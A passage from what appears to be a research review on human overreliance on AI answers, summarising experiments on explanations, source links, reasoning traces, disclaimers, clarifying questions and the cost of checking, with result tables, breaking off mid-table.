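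The table shows how much more people overrelied in the first condition of each pair than in the second. The estimates appear to be on a log-odds scale, where 0 means no difference. On that scale, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high in the first condition.

| Comparison | Maze | Difference in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs. highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
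| No explanation vs. highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs. highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written path vs. highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written path vs. highlighted path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1 cent vs. 50 cents per right answer | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

A highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where solving the maze took much more work than following the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected a reduction in the medium mazes, but they didn't find a clear one.

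The written path described the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), and people who saw it overrelied about as much as people who saw no explanation. This is the best evidence for the model because the two explanations contained the same information and differed mainly in how hard they were to check.

Raising the reward from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, but the highlighted path made a bigger difference in the same study (2.47 on the same scale). This fits with the modest effect of the ten-cent stakes in the film-question experiments and suggests that designers may gain more by making answers easier to check than by reminding people how much is at stake.

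People were also willing to pay for explanations that saved them effort. In the last study, 76 people chose between a maze with only the AI's recommendation, for 100 credits, and one that also had an explanation, for fewer. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

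In one small test, the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect where the path goes wrong can also detect that the answer hasn't been justified, so it could withhold the answer instead.

The main doubt is how far these results apply outside mazes. In the maze studies, every wrong answer came with an explanation containing a definite, visible mistake, whereas a chatbot may give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier started two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because the effect didn't appear to be large. They suspect that the longer passages weren't harder, since people could skim them for keywords. That may be right, but the strongest evidence for the model still comes from a task they turned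 to after a more realistic one hadn't worked.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

They compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a way to color the points of a large network with three colors so that no two connected points match can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a proposed coloring by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a highlighted path through a maze is easier to check than to find.

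Text highlighting can also let readers verify an answer, depending on the question. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader doesn't know whether the review turns negative later. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reader has to read the whole review to check the answer.

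Fok and Weld therefore argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's process matters little. A long list of a model's internal weights could be faithful but useless to the reader. A proof written after the fact could let the reader check the answer even if it had nothing to do with how the AI found it.

They support the argument with a list of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. By their count, explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24, they found complementary performance only three times, and each time the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce it without an explanation.

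The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were available. One of their five successes, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues, whose team included Fok and Weld, had earlier counted it among the experiments without complementary performance because the AI reportedly outperformed top players.

An explanation can often confirm a right answer but not rule out a wrong one. In a maze, a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way to the exit, so a reader who spots the mistake might reject a right answer or have to solve the maze from scratch. Sometimes the reader also needs to see the alternatives. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one of them is little help, but Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each would help. Some questions, such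 as whether a defendant will reoffend, have answers that nobody can verify when the decision is made.

This theory fits the earlier result that full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones in the network and grammar tasks. It is less encouraging about explanations from chatbots, which often support a claim the reader can't check with several others the reader can't check either.

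### Arguments for one side and for both

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested explanations from ChatGPT (then based on GPT-3.5) on 80 people, who each judged whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection that people had written to fool others.

One group of 16 people saw only the claims. A second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, which stood in for a search engine. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and a fourth saw two ChatGPT arguments, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. The last group saw both the Wikipedia passages and the explanation shown to the third group. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 percent of the time.

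The table gives the share of claims that people judged correctly. The two overall figures marked "about" are estimates from the columns beside them.

| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
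| Arguments for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

One-sided explanations helped people as much as the passages overall and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help at all. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors.

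Compared with one-sided explanations, arguments for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. At those rates, they lead to more correct decisions only if the AI is right less than 60 percent of the time. They were also no better than the passages. Part of the effect may have come from leaving out the verdict, since people had to choose between the two arguments.

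Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is more reliable, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. If the goal is only to get as many answers right as possible, one-sided explanations would beat the passages once the AI was right more than about 70 percent of the time, assuming people responded in the same way. Today's chatbots may well be that accurate on many everyday questions, but people reading one-sided explanations would still struggle to catch the remaining mistakes.

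According to their comments, people who saw only a one-sided explanation and correctly rejected it based 41 percent of those decisions on contradictions within the explanation. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it.

When people saw arguments for both sides, they based 42 percent of their decisions on which argument seemed stronger and 27 percent on both arguments pointing to the same answer. Sometimes ChatGPT couldn't argue for the wrong side even when instructed to, which revealed the correct answer. A newer model might argue the wrong side more smoothly, which could make this design less effective.

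### Explanations compared with sources

Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment separated the effects of explanations and sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

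| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, answer right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed, answer wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence, answer wrong (out of 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Rating of the justification, answer right (out of 7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification, answer wrong (out of 7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

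When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers generally sounded more plausible.

Adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's answers by 11 points when they were right and by about 5 points when they were wrong. People rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost the same (5.52 and 5.51). Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong (28 percent, compared with 65 percent without an explanation). So the explanations removed some of the doubt that might have led people to check further.

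Adding sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People were therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, an improvement few of the designs so far have achieved. They also took longer when sources were shown, about 1.4 minutes per wrong answer instead of 0.9.

When people saw both, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as with no support, but more of the right ones. The combination would therefore produce more correct decisions than sources alone if the AI were right more than about 57 percent of the time. Sources alone are better where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

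Most participants never opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37 percent of the time if they opened a source, compared with 24 percent if they had sources but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. The sources were also real, relevant and generally accurate, unlike some links that chatbots provide.

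Contradictions helped people reject wrong answers here too. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so the questions may explain part of the gap.

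Linking claims more closely to evidence doesn't necessarily reduce reliance on AI answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches claims with evidence in an LLM's answers about scholarly work. The 26 participants trusted the LLM less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. Time pressure may be part of the reason, since several of them did little editing.

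### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent LLMs write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that traces don't always reflect what the model computed, even though they look like an account of how it reached its answer. It also cites evidence that a correct trace is only loosely linked to a correct answer. The major companies generally show users a summary instead of the full trace.

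Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates eight difficult math, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
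|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The figures don't support a sharp contrast between traces and arguments for and against. The researchers conclude that only the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces persuaded people whether or not the answer was right. But people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They made as many correct judgments as people who saw both sides. Each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The argument for the answer is the only design here that raised acceptance of wrong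 answers, and only by four points.

People rated 83 percent of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 57 percent of the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards, so they couldn't have described how R1 reached its answers. People seem to have mistaken a clear justification for an account of the process.

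People judged 87 percent of the answers correct when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent when they didn't, but finding it helpful was not a sign that the answer was right. Their judgments were accurate 56 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67 percent when they didn't.

The kind of mistake also affects whether displayed reasoning can expose it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture with a short scenario, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether something in the scenario was morally acceptable, and the AI's verdict. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error. Participants said whether the reasoning had a factual or logical mistake.

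| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, out of 7 | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People usually noticed contradictions and invented details, which they could find by comparing the text with itself or with the picture. They missed most omissions, because finding one means thinking of something that isn't there. Omissions were also the most common error when the researchers examined the reasoning of six models. Confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" made people less likely to report errors, though it didn't measurably change their agreement or trust.

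Park and colleagues asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error, so these rates may overstate how often readers notice errors when nobody asks. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have accepted fewer bad verdicts without it.

### Explanations that anticipate the user's answer

Most of these explanations justify the AI's answer without accounting for what the user thinks. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested a design that predicts how a person would answer and explains where the AI's reasoning differs. If the prediction is right, the user can focus on the disagreement instead of reading a full justification of the AI's answer.

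People who saw these explanations improved their own skill at the task more than people who saw one-sided explanations, and their decisions were no less accurate. Greater skill could in turn reduce overreliance over time, because people need to know something about a task to recognize a bad explanation. One risk of the design is that when the user is right and the AI is wrong, the explanation would present the user's correct answer as a misconception.

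## Warnings, withheld answers and extra steps before acceptance

Designers can also change how people get or accept an AI's answer without changing the reasons it gives. They can put a disclaimer under every answer, give a hint instead of the conclusion, ask the user a question, or require the user to confirm or give a reason before continuing. Most of these designs need no estimate of how likely an answer is to be wrong. This makes them easy to implement, but it also means they apply equally to right and wrong answers, so any improvement in telling them apart has to come from what people do with the extra doubt or effort.

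### Four versions of the same advice

Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 crowdworkers to four versions of advice from GPT-4o. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. People first answered without advice, then saw the advice and answered again. The LSAT advice was right half the time, and the suggested counts for the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

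- **Plain advice:** A recommended answer with an explanation.
- **Disclaimer:** The same text plus a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".
- **Highlighting:** The same text with words in red if their token probability was below about 37 percent and in pink if it was below about 61 percent.
- **Implied answer:** An argument for one LSAT option that never named it, or the steps of a jar calculation without the final result.

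The table shows the results for the LSAT questions. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice.

| LSAT questions | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (RLR) | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice rejected (RSR) | 44% | 56% | 62%* | 63%* |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implied answers both made people reject more wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. At these rates, highlighting leads to more good decisions about whether to follow the AI only if the AI is right in fewer than about 56 percent of disagreements. The threshold for implied answers is about 70 percent. The disclaimer improved both the rate of rejecting wrong advice and the rate of following right advice, so it would help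 at any level of accuracy, but only the improvement in the ratio was statistically significant.

Across all four groups, people got 36.0 percent of the LSAT questions right alone and 46.1 percent after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1 percent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Accepting all the advice would have given them about 50 percent. None of the designs, including the disclaimer, significantly changed accuracy.

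For the jars, Bo and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 400, sees a recommendation of 600 and settles on 500 has moved halfway. They calculated the results under three definitions of relying on the advice: moving towards it at all, moving more than halfway, and moving almost all the way.

| Move that counts as reliance | Measure | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
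|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Helpful advice followed | 91% | 91% | 93% | 67%* |
| Any | Unhelpful advice rejected | 15% | 22% | 23% | 43%* |
| Any | Ratio | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Over halfway | Helpful advice followed | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Over halfway | Unhelpful advice rejected | 39% | 47% | 42% | 55%* |
| Over halfway | Ratio | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Almost all the way | Helpful advice followed | 47% | 39% | 30%* | 34% |
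| Almost all the way | Unhelpful advice rejected | 68% | 79%* | 77% | 67% |
| Almost all the way | Ratio | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

(The drop from 80 to 45 percent has a published p-value of 0.17. That may be a misprint, since the smaller drop from 91 to 67 percent is highly significant.)

No design significantly improved the ratio on this task. When the answer was only implied, people had to finish the calculation to learn what the AI recommended, and many seem to have ignored the advice instead. Estimates were off by 45.7 percent on average before the advice and 47.0 percent after it. Always choosing the more accurate of the two numbers would have cut the error to 29.0 percent.

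People also rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about following the AI than when they made the right one. This pattern was significant across all groups together and within the highlighting group. However, people in the disclaimer group who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. On the jars, only the implied answer led to larger gains in confidence after good decisions than after bad ones.

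People took the longest with the implied answer. In the jar task, it nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first estimate. Highlighting also slowed people down, but the disclaimer hardly did. People found the advice less helpful with any of the three designs than without them, and those who saw highlighting also rated the advice less accurate.

### Why the weakest intervention did best

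Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting advice, while the other designs demanded more effort than people thought worthwhile. Their explanation for the other designs fits the jar results well, but their explanation for the disclaimer is harder to reconcile with the timing, since people with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people without it.

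Another possible explanation is that a reminder to verify helps only when people have some way to do so. The researchers had asked participants not to use outside sources. Participants could still check an argument in an LSAT question, because the question contains everything they needed, but a photograph of a jar of beans hides most of the beans.

The disclaimer's advantage may also be partly luck. The researchers compared the ratio for each of three designs with the ratio for plain advice, on the LSAT task and on each of the three jar measures. Of these 12 comparisons, only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Each design's LSAT figures come from only about 170 decisions. The experiment also doesn't show that the disclaimer was better than the implied answer, because their ratios were close (1.62 and 1.54).

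Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, twice per task, so the study did not test whether it still works after many exposures. Bo and colleagues expect the effect to fade as people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. They think disclaimers may work best for new users or for tools used only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot. For regular users, they suggest varying the warning within the conversation or showing it only when errors are especially likely. The second option would require estimating how reliable each answer is, and uncertainty markers are hard to get right because they need the same estimate.

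### Tests of ChatGPT's own warning

ChatGPT's standing disclaimer is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Medical Brief, a medical news site, reports that conversations about medicine also include a statement that the tool isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the short warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Students chose between two diagnoses for each of three patients, then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9 percent of the time with the warning and 15.3 percent without it.

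The title overstates the result, because there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. The researchers also wrote the cases to be ambiguous, so the experiment can't show whether the students became better at telling good advice from bad. The confidence interval is wide enough to be compatible with the warning halving or doubling the odds of a change.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same disclaimer on readers of a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics. Their first experiment had 603 participants in six groups. Showing the disclaimer after the article did not significantly affect people's trust in AI-generated information or how far they adopted the article's claims.

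A longer passage shown before the article, explaining why AI systems produce biased or false text, did lower people's general trust. But it didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning, another case in which trust and reliance didn't change together. In a second experiment, correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence, and combining the correction with the passage eliminated it.

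The best evidence for general warnings comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a 2024 study in which Nahar, Seo and colleagues asked 419 people to rate the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle fabrications, and six contained obvious ones, such as changing a color from white to neon green. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer, modeled on ChatGPT's 2023 warning, which mentioned possible inaccuracies "about people, places, or facts".

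| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy of true answers, out of 5 | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Rated accuracy with subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Rated accuracy with obvious fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtle fabrications recognized as inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Obvious fabrications recognized as inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered people's belief in false answers without lowering their belief in true ones, so they distinguished the two better, even though the warning appeared on every answer and didn't indicate which were false. But the effects were small, and people were no less willing to "like" or share the false answers. The researchers also asked everyone to judge accuracy, which ordinary users rarely do, and nobody had to make a decision based on an answer.

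A general warning may help only people who already have the means to spot the mistake, which would explain why these results differ. Many of Nahar and colleagues' participants said they had recognized false answers by their faulty logic or lack of common sense, and people could check an LSAT argument by reasoning. Readers of the economics article had no similarly easy way to check it. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has varied both how easily people can check an answer and whether they see a warning.

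Making a warning more prominent may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, varied the position and boldness of disclaimers for 52 people and found no significant difference in how much they said the disclaimers influenced them. The evidence is weak because it relies on self-reports. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the version rated most influential. One participant said that a disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

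Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people notice AI errors and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Warnings about where a particular system tends to fail, which give people a reason to check some answers and not others, look more promising. The review cites work by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch errors in three areas.

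Companies may also use disclaimers to reduce their legal liability, though Blanchard and colleagues think they offer limited protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

Information about an AI system can also change how much people use it without helping them judge its output. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts with AI suggestions, on subjects such as a favorite food. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on topics such as religion and security. Seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of the final text by about 20 percent on average. Most suggestions had nothing to do with those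 values, and a text about a favorite food has no right answer. The result matters for people who want their writing to sound like themselves, but it doesn't show that participants became better at rejecting bad suggestions.

### A search assistant that teaches checking

An assistant can go further than implying an answer and refuse to help with the conclusion at all. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that coached people in evaluating sources. It taught strategies such as lateral reading (leaving a web page to see what other sources say about it) and looking over the search results before clicking on one.

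The 261 participants each answered one medical question, such as whether traction helps with lower back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI summary above the results, and the researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer. The third group had the search results, the wrong summary and the coaching chatbot.

| | Search results | Wrong summary | Wrong summary and chatbot |
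|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one search result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The wrong summary significantly reduced accuracy. People with the chatbot scored nine points higher than people with only the summary, but this could easily be chance because each group had fewer than a hundred people. Bink and colleagues write that the chatbot group matched the group with ordinary search results. This overstates the result, since the chatbot group scored almost 14 points lower. That difference missed significance only because the researchers had set a stricter threshold to allow for testing several hypotheses.

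The coaching seems to have replaced the checking it was meant to encourage. Nearly everyone in the group used the chatbot, usually before searching, and conversations averaged about three minutes. Fewer than half then opened any search result. Across all three groups, people who opened at least one result were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who opened none, although more careful people may have been more likely to open one.

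Opening a result wasn't a reliable check either. The correct answer to two of the three questions was "no", but snippets that supported only a "yes" were about twice as common as those that supported only a "no", and people overwhelmingly clicked on "yes" snippets first.

This experiment is only a partial test of withholding answers, because the chatbot group could still read the wrong answer in the summary. The chatbot also had no access to people's searches or results, so it couldn't point out a weak source. A chatbot that could do so might save people effort instead of adding to it. Some participants appreciated the approach ("It made me think rather than just searching without thinking"), but others wanted the chatbot to answer the question.

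### Questions back to the user

Chatbots increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer, such as whether a traveler prefers a museum or a park. Companies add these questions to make answers more useful, not to reduce overreliance. But the questions also add a step that gets people to think about the task, so we might expect them to make people more careful.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found the opposite. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, with three fixed requirements per task. Half the participants got the AI's recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and each of the other two broke one. People could find the mistakes by comparing each recommendation with the list of requirements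 beside it.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged, no mistake | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, one mistake | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Identified the mistake in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences were significant except the one for identifying the mistake. Acceptance rose by similar amounts for sound and faulty recommendations, so the questions mainly made people more accepting. Part of the increase is harmless, because people had fewer reasons to ask for changes when the recommendations reflected their preferences. But that doesn't explain why more people accepted recommendations that broke a requirement.

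The AI's questions seem to have made people feel that the topics they covered were settled. In one task, people needed a lock that could be installed within a week, and the AI asked whether they wanted to install it themselves. The faulty recommendation fit their answer but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60 percent of the recommendations with a mistake in a topic the AI had asked about, compared with 43 percent when the mistake was elsewhere. Personalization could also explain this difference, since the recommendations reflected people's stated preferences only on the topics the AI had asked about.

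At the end of the study, the researchers pointed out each mistake and asked people whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed it had kept the faulty part of the recommendation 24 percent of the time. Those who said they had only suspected that something was wrong had kept it 90 percent of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92 percent). People may have exaggerated their suspicions in hindsight, but the results suggest that vague doubt, which is about all a general disclaimer can produce, often isn't enough to make people reject an answer.

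Questions that ask people to examine an answer may work better than questions about their preferences. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people were better at recognizing flawed claims when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a comparison of several interface designs, likewise reports that reflective questions led people to question the AI's reasoning.

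### Confirming an answer or giving a reason

A stricter design makes people confirm that they have checked an answer, or explain why they accept it, before they can use it. There is little direct evidence on such steps. The closest test is Ghosh and colleagues' writing experiment, in which neither single prompt worked clearly better than a plain click to proceed. But every group had to do something before continuing, so the experiment can't show whether the click itself had any effect.

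People can click a confirmation button without checking the AI's answer. Requiring them to write a reason makes this harder, but they can still copy the AI's explanation, which may be as wrong as its answer.

Requiring people to justify accepting an answer, but not rejecting it, would make rejection easier. The rule could therefore reduce overreliance simply by making people reject more answers, including right ones. Designers could avoid this by asking for a reason in both cases. An experiment on such a rule would need to compare it with a plain confirmation button and with no extra step.

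Zheng and colleagues suggest asking people to check the answer against a particular requirement instead of asking for another confirmation. For the smart lock, the interface could show the delivery date next to the installation deadline and ask whether the lock will arrive in time. They haven't tested this, but unlike a standing disclaimer or a confirmation button, it would give people a specific mistake to look for.

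## Whether these designs make checking easier or only move the effort

Showing a delivery date next to an installation deadline prompts people to check an answer and makes the check quicker, while a standing disclaimer only prompts the check. Warnings, confirmation buttons and most forcing functions also prompt people to check more without making each check easier. Good highlights and uncertainty markers show where a check is most likely to be useful. Source links and some explanations reduce the time and effort a user needs to find out whether an answer is right.

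### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier formula for the cost-benefit model assumed that a check always leads to the right answer. A slightly fuller rule allows for checks that miss errors. Checking pays when

(chance of error) × (chance that the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of answers are wrong, a check finds 80 percent of errors, and each missed error wastes 60 minutes of the user's time. Checking an answer then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. A sensible user would skip a check that takes six minutes, but would do it if a link to the exact supporting passage cut the time to two minutes.

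Now suppose the system has no such link but marks one answer in seven as doubtful. Of the marked answers, 40 percent are wrong, compared with 5 percent of the rest, so the overall error rate is still 10 percent. The six-minute check saves an average of 19.2 minutes on a marked answer and 2.4 minutes on an unmarked one, so she should check only the marked answers.

The table shows what each approach costs over 70 answers, seven of them wrong.

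| Approach | Minutes spent checking | Errors missed | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 7 | 420 |
| Six-minute check on every answer | 420 | 1.4 | 504 |
| Six-minute check on marked answers | 60 | 3.8 | 288 |
| Two-minute check on every answer | 140 | 1.4 | 224 |

Checking every answer at six minutes each leaves a user worse off than never checking. A user who ignores a plain "please verify" may therefore be acting reasonably, because the request doesn't change any of the terms in the rule, though it could help someone who had underestimated the chance of error. A design that forces the six-minute check catches most of the errors but still makes the user worse off by this measure. The link does better than the marker here mainly because it makes the unmarked answers worth checking too, and they contain three of the seven errors.

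The user also considers only her own share of the loss. If an error wastes 60 minutes but 45 of them are a colleague's, the check is worth only 1.2 minutes to her, so she skips even the two-minute link. Courts that penalize lawyers for invented citations increase the lawyers' share of the loss, but this hasn't ended the problem. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026.

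Their review of 18 studies of people using AI advice separates being skeptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. It also separates trying to verify an answer from succeeding. In the rule's terms, people try to verify an answer when it takes little effort, but whether they succeed depends on how likely the check is to find the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but by the review's classification only six examined verification. When someone in the other studies accepted a wrong answer, we often can't tell whether they never checked or checked and missed the mistake.

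### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people do when checking is easy but optional. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and for each person three of the six answers were wrong. A button below the chatbot opened Google results for the question. People could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

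Eighty-two people opened at least one web page that wasn't an AI tool on every one of the six questions, and another 63 never opened one. People were no more likely to open one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to do so when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief also led them to reject right answers.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. People who trusted them more opened fewer outside sources and were more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Yazan and colleagues describe this as the effect of prior trust, but they gave people the trust questionnaire after the six questions. People who caught the chatbot in a mistake while checking might have reported less trust as a result.

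Half the participants had a warm chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". The warm tone had no clear effect on how often they checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large but just missed statistical significance, so a warm tone may make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

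Overreliance persisted despite access to web search, and opening more ordinary web pages wasn't associated with better answers. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Yazan and colleagues picked topics on which online sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, the chatbot wrongly answered "Venezuela" to a question about plant diversity, and a Wikipedia page supports that ranking. Checking took little effort but was unlikely to reveal the error.

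The participants may also be unusual, because most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

### What a search finds when the evidence is good

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested search on easier questions in *Catch Me if You Search*. Their 560 participants each rated the accuracy of nine LLM answers to general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. As in the earlier experiment on warnings, a third of the answers were true, a third contained subtle fabrications and a third contained obvious ones.

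One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Average rating, out of 5 | Answer only | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy with subtle fabrications | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
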